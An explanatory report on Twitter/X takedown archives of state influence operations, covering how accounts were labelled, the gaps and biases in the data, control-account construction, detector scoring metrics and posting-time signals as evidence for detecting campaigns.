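# State influence operation takedown datasets as evidence for detecting AI-generated campaigns

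## What platforms released about state influence operations

An influence operation, often called an information operation in research papers, is a covert, organised effort to sway public debate. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote et al., 2024) dates one of the earliest documented cases to 2012, on a South Korean social media platform. In the most famous case, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that employed people to run fake accounts, interfered in the 2016 US presidential election.

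Social media companies search for accounts used in state influence operations and remove them. The posts usually disappear with the accounts, leaving outsiders with only the company's description. Between October 2018 and October 2022, however, Twitter, now called X, released the posts of accounts it had removed as state-backed operations. This report calls each release a takedown archive and the accounts in it campaign accounts. Seckin and colleagues note that researchers have relied mainly on this Twitter material to describe how operations work and to build methods for detecting them. The last release came about a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the archives document campaigns from before large language models (AI systems that generate text) were in everyday use. Whether findings from the archives apply to campaigns that such models write and run depends first on what the files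 contain.

### The accounts in an operation

A troll farm is an office where paid staff run invented personas, known as sockpuppets. A bot is an account run by software that posts on a schedule or directly from a news feed. Many accounts fall between the two, and *X under Musk’s leadership* uses the word "cyborg" for automated accounts that people assist. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of February 2021 Twitter Takedowns* (2021) describes an example in a network with ties to the Armenian government. Some of the network's accounts posed as news sites and automatically relayed Azerbaijani articles. They occasionally carried an original post, usually pro-Armenian, that someone had sent using different software.

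Amplifier accounts write little. They repost and follow to make other accounts' messages look popular. *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, by DiResta, Cryst and colleagues, describes an account with 732 followers that produced more than 300 reposts a day, in a network with technical links to China. Operators also hijack other people's accounts by breaking into them, or buy old ones. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) judged that many accounts in the archive were probably repurposed or purchased, because their older posts were spam or advertising. More simply, an operator can rename an account it already has. A Saudi-linked account for a fake Qatari government in exile had over 90,000 followers and a creation date of 2016, but the Stanford analysts found strong evidence that it had not used that name before 2020.

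One account can fit several of these descriptions, since "bot" describes how an account works, "amplifier" what it is used for and "hijacked" where it came from. The archive has no column for any of them and records only that Twitter tied the account to an operation. A detector trained on it therefore learns to recognise members of operations, but the labels don't show whether software or a person wrote the posts.

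### The growth and closure of Twitter's archive

The first release came in October 2018, when Twitter published 3,841 accounts that it tied to the Internet Research Agency and 770 that it thought might come from Iran. The data included more than 10 million posts and 2 million images and videos, some dating back to 2009. Twitter had promised the US Congress regular reports on foreign interference, and it gave a few specialists early access, including the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab. The Los Angeles Times' *Twitter shares millions of tweets linked to Russia and Iran* (2018) reported the lab's finding that the agency had posted far more in Russian than in English, especially in late 2014 and early 2015, when Russia was fighting in Ukraine. Twitter later reattributed 228 of the 3,841 accounts to Venezuela, leaving 3,613 for the agency.

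By July 2020 Twitter's archive held more than 54,000 accounts and 160 million posts, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Information Operations with Twitter Data Launch Event* (2020). In December 2021 Twitter put the total at 37 datasets from 17 countries, with over 200 million posts and nine terabytes of media. In the same announcement, it added eight more operations, with 3,465 accounts, from Mexico, China, Russia, Tanzania, Uganda and Venezuela. X later gave 37 as the total up to early 2022, so the official figure seems to leave out those eight.

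Research papers give other totals for the same Twitter archive. Nwala et al. (2023) refer to "over 141" datasets from 21 countries, and *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023), which reuses their comparison accounts, repeats the number. Neither breaks it down. It is most likely the number of downloadable files, because Twitter split each operation across several; Seckin and colleagues describe piecing single campaigns together from multiple files using the platform's notes. Guo and Vosoughi (2022), in *A Large-Scale Longitudinal Multimodal Dataset of State-Backed Information Operations on Twitter*, have 28 sub-datasets, since they kept releases from the same country separate and used only posts from 2015 to 2018. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* covers 23 operations and 84,262 accounts. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations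 Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, cover 43 operations. Because these papers share a source, agreement between two of them is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Early in 2022, Twitter stopped publishing new datasets and began sharing them with a closed group, the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium. That September, Reuters' *Twitter expands research group to study content moderation* (2022) reported that Twitter had opened the group to applications from academics, civil society and journalists after a pilot phase. Applicants needed a research affiliation, experience with large datasets, a public-interest project and secure storage. Twitter rejected undergraduates, people who worked mainly in industry or government, and anyone who planned to pass the data to a government.

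The consortium soon stopped receiving new data. It received 15 datasets on 24 August 2022, and the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Pro-Kremlin Twitter Network Takes Aim at Ukraine and COVID-19* analysed one of them. Six more followed on 26 October. DiResta (2026), who worked on the outside analyses at Stanford, recalls in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that Elon Musk bought the company the next day. There were no further releases, and DiResta describes the takedown that X announced in August 2026 as its first public one in years.

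### What one record holds

For each operation, Twitter published a file of accounts, a file of posts, and the media. *Dataset for detecting and characterizing Arab computation propaganda on X* (Almotairy, Abdullah and Alahmadi, 2024) lists the fields for a Saudi release. Each row of the post file repeats the account's details and adds twenty fields about the post.

| Field | What it contains | What a researcher can ask of it |
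|---|---|---|
| Post time | Date, hour and minute | Do the accounts keep office hours, or post in step? |
| Text and language | The full wording | Do accounts copy one another? |
| Hashtags, links, mentions | A list of each | Do accounts push the same items? |
| Posting software | The program that sent the post | Did a person use a phone, or a script post automatically? |
| Account creation date | The day the account opened | Did many accounts open together? |
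| Repost, reply and quote references | IDs of the original post, and of the user reposted or answered | Who amplifies whom? |
| Reaction counts | Likes, replies, quotes and reposts | Did anybody respond? |
| Profile | Name, description, stated location, followers | Whom does the account pretend to be? |

Guo and Vosoughi print a sample record from the Chinese release of May 2020. At 03:59 on 16 April 2018, an account with its language set to simplified Chinese posted in English. The post included the hashtag #VersaceTribute and one image, mentioned two other users, and got no likes or reposts.

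Twitter's archive of state propaganda contains a lot of unrelated material, such as fashion hashtags, because Twitter released the whole timeline of every campaign account, including whatever a hijacked account had posted before the operator took it over. When Almotairy and colleagues sorted the Saudi posts into 14 groups by topic, only one group was political, while four consisted of prayers and three of poems. To filter out unrelated posts, ASPI kept only those from the last 90 days of each account's activity, after samples showed that this window had the highest share of relevant political content. The archive also includes overt state media. More than 300,000 of the 560,571 posts in the Iranian release of February 2021 came from the official account of the Spanish-language broadcaster HispanTV, so any average over that release mostly describes HispanTV's posts.

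In the public files, Twitter also hashed the user ID and screen name of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, replacing them with a scrambled code. The code stays the same from post to post, so researchers can follow an account through the data but cannot look up who it was. Consortium members received the unhashed version. Both versions lack posts that were already gone from the site at the time of the takedown, which favours careful operators. For example, the Stanford analysts suspected that the fake Qatari government account had deleted its earlier posts before changing its name. Some accounts never posted. ASPI counted 4,557 of the 5,361 accounts in seven Russian datasets as active.

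The archive also omits the posts by ordinary users that campaign accounts reposted or answered. Twitter gave only the IDs of those posts. *Maximum entropy networks for large scale social network node analysis* reports an attempt to fetch the missing posts in August 2021. Of the outside posts reposted by the Cuban operation, 77 per cent were still online, compared with only 28 per cent for a Chinese operation.

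The largest known gap is in the Saudi data. Twitter suspended more than 88,000 accounts but disclosed only 5,929, consisting of a core group and a random sample of the spam accounts around it. Twitter said it withheld the rest because some might be hijacked accounts with innocent owners, and because researchers had asked it to filter out unrelated spam. It never released the technical evidence behind any of its takedowns, such as internet addresses, login patterns and device details, which considerably limits how far anyone can trust the labels.

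### Other platforms, and access in 2026

Meta has mostly published blog posts and threat reports that describe the networks it removed. The House Intelligence Committee released the best-known raw material from Facebook, 3,517 advertisements bought by the Internet Research Agency, as redacted PDF files. Reddit named 944 suspicious accounts with possible links to the same agency. In *Twitter's Information Operations*, Suiche and Basel called Twitter's datasets partial but better than its competitors', and suggested that Google's Threat Analysis Group start publishing some of its own.

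Post-level data allows comparisons that a written summary does not. In 2022 Facebook and Twitter each removed part of the same small network, whose accounts posed as Floridians opposed to Senator Marco Rubio. DiResta and colleagues examined both parts and found a nearly identical post with the same image on each platform. It appeared on Twitter about 19 hours earlier.

Access has since become much worse. Pote and colleagues report in October 2026 that X no longer offers the archive, and they cite a September 2024 web-archive copy of its download page. X now charges very high prices for its API, the interface through which programs read and write posts. It has also removed the posting-software field from the data, so researchers cannot collect this signal for new accounts even if they pay. Copies of the old material survive, including a labelled version of 26 campaigns that the Observatory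 on Social Media (2024), at Indiana University, shares on request. The Observatory refuses institutions with ties to foreign militaries and those in seven countries, including China, Iran and Russia, where several of the operations began.

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act provides another route to data by obliging very large platforms to share it with vetted researchers who study systemic risks in the Union. In September 2022, before the European Commission had settled the detailed rules, ten Thije's *Twitter Alludes to Implementing Article 40, DSA (Data Access & Scrutiny)* compared the article with Twitter's consortium. The law covered more data, since Twitter shared only the operations it chose to share. The consortium accepted a wider range of people, including journalists, whereas the law limited access to research organisations or non-profit bodies that were free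 of commercial interests and would publish openly. Article 40 gives researchers the right to apply for data for a particular project, but it does not oblige platforms to publish the accounts they remove, so it does not replace an archive that anyone could download and re-analyse.

### Effort and effect

The six datasets from October 2022 cover networks that pretended to be in the United States and posted about that November's midterm elections. Twitter used technical evidence to link three of the networks to China and three to Iran. DiResta and colleagues warn, however, that a skilled operator can fake such evidence and that a network's location does not establish that a state was in charge.

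| Network | Apparent origin | Accounts | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10Votes | Iran | 5 | 5,832 |
| EvenPolitics | Iran | 37 | 109,410 |
| Follow Back Resistance | Iran (some signs of Israel) | 16 | 24,579 |
| Florida anti-Rubio | China | 3 | 396 |
| #LeadFromWithin | China | 22 | 255,604 |
| Pro-China | China | 1,872 | 310,043 |

Together they published 705,864 posts, of which 592,333 (84 per cent) had no likes. DiResta's rule for reading such data is that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*." The number of posts had little relation to the number of likes. The 16 accounts of Follow Back Resistance wrote 3.5 per cent of the posts but collected about 1.36 million likes, largely because they had joined a community of anti-Trump users who follow and repost one another. The #LeadFromWithin network posted ten times as much and got about a third as many likes.

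Engagement counts can also understate an account's audience. Many of these posts were reposts, and Twitter credits a like on a repost to the original author, so a zero in the like column does not always mean that nobody was reading. One account in the 10Votes network, which posed as a progressive advocacy group, had only 2,244 followers. But several progressive politicians it praised, including the Senate candidate John Fetterman, replied with thanks, and a Washington television station quoted one of its posts. The archive includes neither the replies nor the broadcast. Twitter also removed the networks before the election, so nobody knows what they would have achieved otherwise. The files are good evidence of what operators did, when, and with which tools, which is the evidence needed for detection.

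### How papers score a detector

To test a detector, researchers mix accounts labeled as part of a campaign with control accounts, which are collected for comparison and lack that label. They hide the labels, run the detector, and count its mistakes. Suppose a test has five accounts of each kind, and the detector scores each account for suspicion. The campaign accounts score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the control accounts score 0.7, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05. If the researchers flag every account above 0.5, they flag four accounts, three of them from the campaign.

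Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are campaign accounts, here 3/4 or 0.75. Recall is the share of campaign accounts that the detector flagged, 3/5 or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 = 0.67

AUC needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign account scores higher than a randomly chosen control account. In the example, the campaign account scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.84. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

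A useless detector can still get a decent F1 score. If the researcher flags all ten accounts, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is again 0.67. Nwala et al. found a real case when comparing published bot detectors on a set in which half the accounts were bots. One method labeled every account a bot and scored 0.499 for precision, 1.0 for recall and 0.666 for F1. Its F1 was higher than that of another method that did distinguish between accounts, with a precision of 0.796 and a recall of 0.529. AUC would have revealed the problem, because a detector that treats all accounts alike gets 0.5.

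AUC also has a limitation, because it does not reflect the number of innocent accounts. If the example had 100 control accounts instead of five, with the same spread of scores, the detector would still wrongly flag one in five of them. Recall would stay at 0.60 and AUC at 0.84, but the detector would now flag 20 control accounts along with its three campaign accounts, and precision would drop to 0.13. On a live platform, ordinary users outnumber campaign accounts by far more than 20 to 1, so a detector with an excellent AUC can still be wrong about nearly every account it flags.

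## How accounts were labelled, and whom they are compared with

Precision and recall are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. Twitter decided which accounts belonged to a campaign and did not share its evidence. It published no comparable data on ordinary accounts, so researchers had to collect their own.

### How a platform ties an account to a state

A platform has much more data about an account than its readers do. It can record the network address and device used for each login, and the email address or phone number used to sign up. If forty accounts with different names and home towns all log in from one phone, a single operator probably runs them, whatever they post. Outsiders have no substitute for these records. In First Draft's *Facebook’s ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*, Alex Stamos points out that a hacker leaves malware to analyse, whereas an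 influence operation uses the platform as its designers intended. He says the technical data that does exist is "almost uniquely available to the companies".

Tying the accounts to a government is harder than tying them to each other. Stamos (2018), in *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?*, separates finding the group that runs the accounts from finding its sponsor. The owner of a network address is weak evidence for either, because operators rent commercial servers or work through other people's hacked computers. Stamos lists four kinds of evidence: political motive, coordination with known groups, familiar methods and technical traces. Facebook would not comment publicly on motive, and it did not rely on methods alone because another group can copy them. In July 2018 it removed 32 pages and accounts, including a page that once had a known Internet Research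 Agency account as an administrator. Facebook did not name a culprit, because genuine political groups had also interacted with the agency's material and the technical traces were too weak to settle the matter.

Twitter applied a similar standard to its archive. It removed manipulative accounts regardless of who ran them, but explained in June 2019 that it published their posts only if it had "clear, verifiable associations" with a state-affiliated actor. The evidence for these associations varied by case. China blocks Twitter, so many of the Chinese accounts connected through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. ASPI reports that others connected directly from specific mainland IP addresses that the authorities had left unblocked. Twitter (2020) used technical signals to link a Turkish network to the ruling party's youth wing and to a central system that controlled hacked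 accounts.

Twitter sometimes got the sponsor wrong. In February 2019 it moved 228 accounts from the Russian list to Venezuela, which invalidated central parts of an earlier Bloomberg article about Russian trolling in 2017, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019). The archive also includes 764 accounts located in Venezuela that, as ASPI notes, Twitter could not tie to a government campaign. Twitter later concluded that a commercial company had run another 33 accounts directly connected with that group. So a few of the accounts labelled "state-backed" may have had no state sponsor. This is a bigger problem for comparing the habits of different countries' operators than for detection, since the accounts could still be working together under one controller.

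In the same 2019 statement, Twitter warned outsiders against searching for accounts that resemble those in the archive. It argued that operators imitate legitimate users, so the search also catches real people who happen to share a political view. Most detectors in this field rely on such resemblance. The objection is fair, although Twitter had an obvious interest in discouraging outside estimates of how much manipulation it hosted. Researchers can test it by running a detector on ordinary accounts and counting the false alarms.

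### What the label covers

Because Twitter labelled accounts and released their whole timelines, the label covers every post, whether or not the post served the campaign.

Little of the material in a release may concern the campaign that Twitter described. Twitter described its first Chinese release, in August 2019, as an operation against the Hong Kong protests. ASPI's study of the release, *Tweeting Through the Great Firewall* (Uren, Thomas and Wallis, 2019), counted about 1,600 posts from 112 accounts aimed directly at the protests, as quoted in Awakening Chinese's *Australian Think Tank Report Reveals Details About China’s Twitter Disinformation Campaign* (2019). The whole set had 3.6 million posts from 940 accounts, according to The Youth Times' *Blocked Chinese Twitter Accounts Targeted Beijing Critics* (2019), so fewer than one post in 2,000 was aimed directly at the protests. Some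 of the rest belonged to older campaigns against critics of the Chinese government, such as the exiled businessman Guo Wengui. Much of it was spam, and ASPI's study includes a chapter on repurposed spam accounts. ChinaTalk's *China's Hopeless Twitter Influence Operations* found that every post in the 2019 data with more than 1,000 likes promoted pornography. It also found that some accounts kept posting spam after their first political message, so researchers cannot clean the data just by cutting each timeline at the date of takeover.

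Commercial and political work overlapped in other operations. In June 2020 Twitter released 1,152 accounts connected with Current Policy, a pro-Kremlin media outlet. Many of the most popular accounts belonged to a business that sold reposts, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of June 2020 Twitter takedowns linked to China, Russia and Turkey* (2020). These included humour and photography accounts that rarely posted about politics.

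The Turkish release of the same month contains 7,340 accounts, including some that the operators had hacked from organisations critical of President Erdoğan. Posts that these organisations wrote before they were hacked carry the same label as the propaganda. A text classifier trained on this release would therefore learn from some opposition posts as examples of a pro-government campaign. An account classifier has a related problem, because a hacked account's record mixes the habits of its original owner with those of the operators.

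### What the archive leaves out

An account entered the archive only if Twitter noticed it, tied it to a state and chose to publish it. That last choice could leave accounts out, as it did with China's 2020 network.

Twitter described a Chinese network with a core of 23,750 accounts that posted the content and about 150,000 amplifiers that engaged with the core to inflate its numbers. It announced that it was releasing 32,242 accounts that day, including 1,152 from Russia and 7,340 from Turkey. The remaining 23,750 equal the Chinese core, so the release included no amplifiers and covered about 14 per cent of the Chinese network. ASPI puts the number of deleted but unpublished amplifiers across all the Chinese releases at 350,000 or more, compared with 28,991 accounts in the published files.

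Twitter's choice to leave out the amplifiers was practical, since most of them had few or no followers. But many detectors look for links between accounts that receive artificial engagement and accounts that provide it, and the files lack the providers. Any measure of how often Chinese campaign accounts reposted one another is therefore likely to be too low. The omission also skews the archive towards accounts that wrote their own posts and away from cheap, mass-produced ones.

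Twitter's archive included only state-backed operations, which excluded whole campaigns. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) gives the example of two American networks that Facebook disclosed, one linked to the youth organisation Turning Point USA and the other to the political consultant Roger Stone. Both had spread to other platforms, but neither appears in Twitter's archive because no state was involved. Twitter could also remove an operation as ordinary spam and count its accounts only in the total of a separate report. At the time, it was challenging up to ten million suspicious accounts a week. François and douek conclude that such disclosures record what a platform chose to investigate and publish under one policy at one time, and they note signs that geography and public relations influenced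 the choice.

Past discoveries also shaped later ones. Twitter credited its removal of the 2020 Chinese network to technical work that followed its study of earlier Chinese operations, and the links that exposed the network were of the same kind as in 2019. An operator who repeated old mistakes was more likely to end up in the archive than one who changed methods. Research papers measure recall only on accounts that Twitter caught and released, and the ones it missed may well be harder to detect.

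### Building a comparison group

ASPI reports that 29 per cent of the posts in the Chinese releases are reposts. Researchers can't use that figure to identify campaign accounts unless they also know the figure for other accounts. If ordinary users discussing Hong Kong repost just as much, the share of reposts doesn't distinguish them from campaign accounts.

The choice of ordinary users for comparison also matters. Seckin and colleagues describe earlier studies that drew their controls from members of the US Congress and the British Parliament, from academics, or from people who followed at least five American politicians. With such controls, a detector could separate Venezuelan campaign accounts from American professors very accurately just by recognising Spanish. Seckin and colleagues instead used hashtags to find accounts outside the campaign that discussed the same subjects at the same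 time.

They treated each of 26 campaigns separately. They listed every hashtag the campaign accounts had used and the dates of use, then searched Twitter for other accounts that had posted the same hashtag on the same date. If a campaign account wrote #election on 10 September 2019, anyone else who used #election that day could become a control. For each control, they downloaded up to 100 posts from that day, on any subject. Finally, they deleted the fields that existed for only one of the two groups and replaced account names, post IDs and links with consistent codes. A researcher can therefore see that a campaign account and a control account shared a link, but not what the link was.

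The hashtag method produced 303,000 control accounts with over 13 million posts, for comparison with about 15,400 campaign accounts from 16 state actors. There are roughly 20 controls for each campaign account overall, but the ratio varies widely. One Russian campaign has five accounts and 780 controls. Nwala et al. built their earlier control set by the same method, so the two sets share many weaknesses.

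Seckin and colleagues checked how much of each campaign's activity the controls also covered.

| What they compared | Median | Lowest campaign | Highest campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that the campaign mentioned, answered or reposted, and that controls engaged with too | 17% | 3% (an Iranian campaign) | 58% (Catalonia) |
| Hashtags that the campaign used, and that controls used too | 31% | 3% (the same Iranian campaign) | 73% (a Venezuelan campaign) |
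| Days on which the campaign posted, and for which control posts exist | 44% | 15% (Egypt and the UAE) | 84% (Ecuador) |

These numbers are low for a control set built to match the campaigns. In a typical campaign, more than two-thirds of the hashtags and more than four-fifths of the accounts it engaged with never appear in the control posts. A detector that relies on those hashtags and accounts may be recognising the campaign's topic or contacts, and testing it against these controls cannot rule that out.

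The largest imbalance is in record length. The 503 Cuban campaign accounts have about 9,500 posts each, while their controls have 45. (The paper describes the 100-post limit once as applying to the matching day and once to the whole account, but controls average about 43 posts either way.) Campaign timelines can span years, whereas a control's posts come from a few days at most. Any measure that needs a long record, such as a daily routine or a long silence, will therefore differ between the two groups even if the people behind the accounts behave identically, and some published differences in timing partly reflect how researchers sampled the controls. Seckin and colleagues suggest comparing only accounts that were active over similar periods.

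They admit several other biases: campaign accounts that never used a hashtag may have no proper counterpart, popular hashtags bring in unusually active users, and nobody checked the controls for coordinated activity. If a campaign account once posted #crypto, for example, the controls may include a network of spam accounts promoting a cryptocurrency. A detector that flagged this network as coordinated would be right, but the scoring would count every account in it as a false alarm.

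### An earlier set with different gaps

The second and third of these problems also appear in the dataset by Guo and Vosoughi, who took their control accounts from an Internet Archive collection of a random 1 per cent of all public posts. For each month of each campaign, they identified the 15 most important hashtags, giving less weight to a hashtag when it shared a post with several others. They kept only the campaign and control posts that contained at least one of these hashtags, which left 667,803 control accounts.

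| | Guo and Vosoughi | Seckin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign data | 28 releases, 14 countries, 2015–2018 | 26 campaigns, 16 state actors, 2007–2020 |
| Source of control posts | Random 1% of public posts | Search of all available posts |
| Matching | Top 15 hashtags of each month | Every hashtag, by day |
| Control accounts | 667,803 | About 303,000 |
| Control posts per account | About 2 | About 43 |
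| Off-topic posts by controls | Removed | Kept |

The older set has two posts per account, which is enough to train a classifier of single posts but too little to learn much about how a control account behaves. Guo and Vosoughi recommended downloading the controls' full timelines to study their behaviour, but X now charges too much for access to make this practical.

They also deleted any control post whose text or image matched a campaign post, ignoring links and mentions. This makes sense for training a classifier on wording, because otherwise the same sentence could appear under both labels. But it also removes posts by ordinary people who reposted the campaign or repeated its slogan. A researcher who then tested whether copied text identifies campaign accounts would overestimate how well it works, because the control posts that matched the campaign's had already been deleted.

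When Guo and Vosoughi checked their controls again, Twitter had suspended 92,649 of them and another 75,125 had disappeared, a quarter of the total. Twitter had not named any of them as state propagandists, and accounts disappear for many reasons. Still, with so many suspensions, it is safest to take "control" to mean only that an account was not labelled.

The date limits also exclude all or nearly all of the Chinese network of 2020, the largest Chinese operation that Twitter published. Most of its accounts opened in late 2019 or later, so only nine of the 23,750 remain in Guo and Vosoughi's data. The Chinese campaigns in Seckin and colleagues' dataset end in 2019, so none of the network appears there. A detector that does well on "China" in either dataset has therefore been tested on few or none of this network's accounts.

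### A finding that did not survive the controls

Imperfect controls can still overturn a result. In 2023 *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* reported that thirteen states had deliberately worked together on Twitter. The evidence was a network of 36,139 reposts, replies, mentions and quotes between campaign accounts of different countries, drawn from an archive of about 120 million posts. For ten of the thirteen states, the timing of cross-border activity differed substantially from that of domestic activity, which the paper took as a sign of separate operations.

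The argument explicitly assumed that everything a campaign account did was part of its operation, and that every interaction between campaign accounts of two states was coordinated. The many unrelated posts in the archive undermine the first assumption. The second comes close to assuming the conclusion. A Cuban account that supports its government has reasons to repost a Venezuelan one without any agreement between the two governments. Ordinary Cubans with the same politics may do so just as often, but the paper had no control accounts to check this.

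Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, ran that check with the controls for the 26 campaigns. They measured direct contact through reposts and replies, and similarity through shared posts, links, hashtags and wording, and through reposts made within ten seconds. For direct contact they gave each account a suspicion score towards another state:

score = (E / T) × (E / P)

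Here E is the number of times the account reposted or replied to the other state's accounts, T is its total number of reposts and replies, and P is the number of original posts by the other state's accounts. An account that makes only ten reposts and replies, five of them to a campaign with 50 posts, scores 5/10 × 5/50 = 0.05. An account that makes 1,000, five of them to a campaign with 5,000 posts, scores 0.000005. Both had five contacts, but the first account devoted half of its reposts and replies to the campaign.

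Pantè and colleagues then used the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the campaign accounts' values with the controls' values. The test measures whether values from one group tend to exceed values from the other, and AUC is based on the same comparison of pairs. They ran 197 tests across pairs of states and types of behaviour, and none gave a statistically significant result. Egypt–UAE and Qatar had looked closely connected when the team added up contacts by country, but the comparison with controls gave p-values of 0.49 for reposts and 0.44 for replies, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly half the time. The lowest p-value they list is 0.39, for Armenia and Russia.

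This removes the statistical support for the 2023 claim only where the two studies overlap, and the controls cover just seven of the original thirteen states. They include both of the paper's case studies, Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran, but not Saudi Arabia, whose accounts started more cross-border interactions than any other state's. Qatar, which belongs to the most striking pair, was not one of the thirteen. The test also compares whole groups, so it could miss a handful of accounts that colluded among hundreds that did not, and the controls' short timelines make their scores imprecise. States may have cooperated on Twitter in ways that these tests would miss, but the contacts between their accounts are not evidence of it, because ordinary users who discussed the same subjects produced similar patterns.

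## Timing: working hours, bursts and synchronised posting

Researchers use the post times in the archive to measure an account's daily and weekly schedule, its bursts of activity around events, and its synchrony with other accounts, meaning that two accounts act on the same item closer together in time than independent users would. None of these measurements uses the text of the posts, so a language model that only writes the text leaves them largely unchanged. Software that also decides when to post can alter all three.

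### Working hours and weekends

The clearest evidence on schedules comes from a court case. Before South Korea's December 2012 presidential election, agents of the National Intelligence Service ran Twitter accounts supporting the conservative candidate, Park Geun-hye. Prosecutors recovered lists of the accounts from the agents' emails. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, found 702 of these accounts in a 10 per cent sample of tweets from June to December 2012. The agents' accounts posted mostly during office hours and much less at weekends. Other Korean-language users posted most after work, and more on Saturdays and Sundays than on weekdays. Most people who tweet in Korean share a time zone, so geography is unlikely to explain the difference.

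The court documents do explain it. The agents met each day to receive their tasks, then went to internet cafés to hide their network addresses. Keller and colleagues see a general management problem here. A supervisor can easily count posts but cannot easily judge whether a fake persona is convincing, so paid staff have a reason to do the minimum. Employers therefore put staff in one office or pay them for fixed hours, and the accounts stop posting when the staff go home.

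Keller and colleagues also used the schedule to check other evidence. They looked for accounts that posted or reposted the same material as the known ones, and found 834 suspects. Their search did not use the hour or weekday of posts, yet the suspects also posted during office hours and less on weekends.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, found that the Internet Research Agency's accounts also posted mostly during office hours, between 09:00 and 18:00 Moscow time, on both Twitter and Reddit. The intended audience made little difference. On a scale where 1 means identical, the hourly profile of the English-language accounts had a similarity of 0.99 to that of the Russian-language accounts and 0.85 to that of ordinary Twitter users. A possible exception is a group of 28 accounts that used Black Lives Matter hashtags, whose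 hours were more like those of ordinary users (0.94) than those of the Russian-language accounts (0.83). Their operators may have adapted the shifts to an American audience, but the group is too small to be sure.

Stable posting hours can help find an operation on a platform where nobody has labelled any accounts. Tian and Rizoiu trained a classifier on the agency's Twitter accounts and tested it on 96 of its Reddit accounts, mixed with ordinary users who posted about as much. Posting hours alone gave an AUC of 0.85 or 0.92, depending on the type of classifier. A classifier based on the meaning of the posts scored 0.98 when trained and tested on Reddit, but only 0.81 when trained on Twitter, because the accounts wrote about different things on the two sites. The number of posts per day was misleading because agency accounts posted more than ordinary users on Twitter but less on Reddit. Using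 it usually ranked ordinary users as more suspicious than agency accounts, with an AUC of 0.125.

Even an AUC of 0.92 leaves many false alarms. With the cut-off set to flag 5 per cent of ordinary Reddit accounts, one version of a classifier that used hours and weekly pattern caught 49 per cent of the agency's accounts and another caught 74 per cent. If ordinary accounts outnumbered campaign accounts by a thousand to one, only about 1.5 per cent of the accounts flagged by the better version would belong to the campaign. The ordinary accounts that the simpler classifier flagged typically posted four times as much on a weekday as on a weekend day, as people who post from work might. The Reddit cut-off also did not work on Twitter, where it flagged 99 per cent of ordinary accounts.

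The comparison is also less clean than the Korean one, because the ordinary Twitter accounts were mostly Western and English-speaking. The classifier may partly be separating Russia's time zone from America's. Posting during Moscow office hours is suspicious only when an account claims to be somewhere with different working hours, such as Texas. Neighbouring countries are also hard to tell apart. A classifier trained on the hours of Iranian campaign accounts ranked the Russian accounts on Reddit at 0.79 or 0.88, because the two countries' working days overlap.

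Accounts in the Chinese archive posted on an increasingly tight schedule. Tian and Rizoiu measured the share of an account's posts that fell in its six busiest hours of the day, which would be 0.25 if it posted evenly around the clock. The share was 0.55 up to 2017, 0.83 in 2018, 0.99 in 2019 and 1.00 in 2020. Until 2018, the accounts posted about 1.1 times as much on a weekday as on a weekend day, but the ratio then rose to 2.4 and 2.7. New accounts with tighter schedules explain part of the change, but 69 per cent of the 209 accounts active in both 2017 and 2019 also tightened their schedules. Fewer posts can make a schedule look tighter by chance, so Tian and Rizoiu compared equal numbers of posts from each year, and nearly all of the increase remained.

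They list staffing, tools and instructions as possible causes. Another is a change of owner, since operators repurposed many of the Chinese accounts. An account with loose hours in 2017 and strict ones in 2019 may have passed from one operator to another. In that case, a sudden tightening of the schedule could help date the takeover.

The timing of posts depends on who or what publishes them. If an employee drafts posts with a language model but publishes them by hand, they still appear during the employee's shift. If software publishes them, an operator can set the hours to match those of the people the accounts pretend to be. Tian and Rizoiu leave it to future work to test whether their signals survive deliberate changes in timing.

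### Bursts around events

On 11 September 2014, a group of Russian campaign accounts started posting about a hoax explosion at a chemical plant in Louisiana, using the hashtag #columbianchemicals. *Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes* (2022) describes the episode in its study of daily post counts for clusters of Russian accounts. A burst like this is strong evidence of coordination, because independent users have no reason to start posting at the same moment about something that did not happen.

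Most bursts follow real news and are harder to interpret. After an official announcement about sanctions, accounts in the same study praised Russian-made goods as better than the sanctioned foreign ones, but patriotic Russians might have done so unprompted. Each cluster also had its own pattern of busy days, a hint, according to the study, that the clusters were separate troll farms with separate assignments.

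A sudden drop in posting can be just as revealing, because a candidate's genuine supporters rarely all stop campaigning in the final week before an election. On 11 December 2012, less than ten days before the South Korean election, an opposition politician exposed an intelligence agent working in an off-site office. Keller and colleagues found that posts from the intelligence service's accounts dropped at once, while ordinary users became more active as the vote approached.

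A group may also stop posting about a subject because the material it was sharing is no longer available. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) followed 40 accounts that promoted suspicious news sites before the 2024 US election. Their links to three of the sites increased after mid-June, then fell sharply after mid-July, probably because the sites went offline. Meanwhile, the accounts promoted a fourth site more and more. No platform had labelled these accounts. The researchers had picked them because they shared the same links, so the selection itself explains some of the similarity in their link-sharing over time. By 1 July more than 500 accounts had linked to the sites, so treating the rise in links as a sign of membership would have included hundreds of accounts from outside the group.

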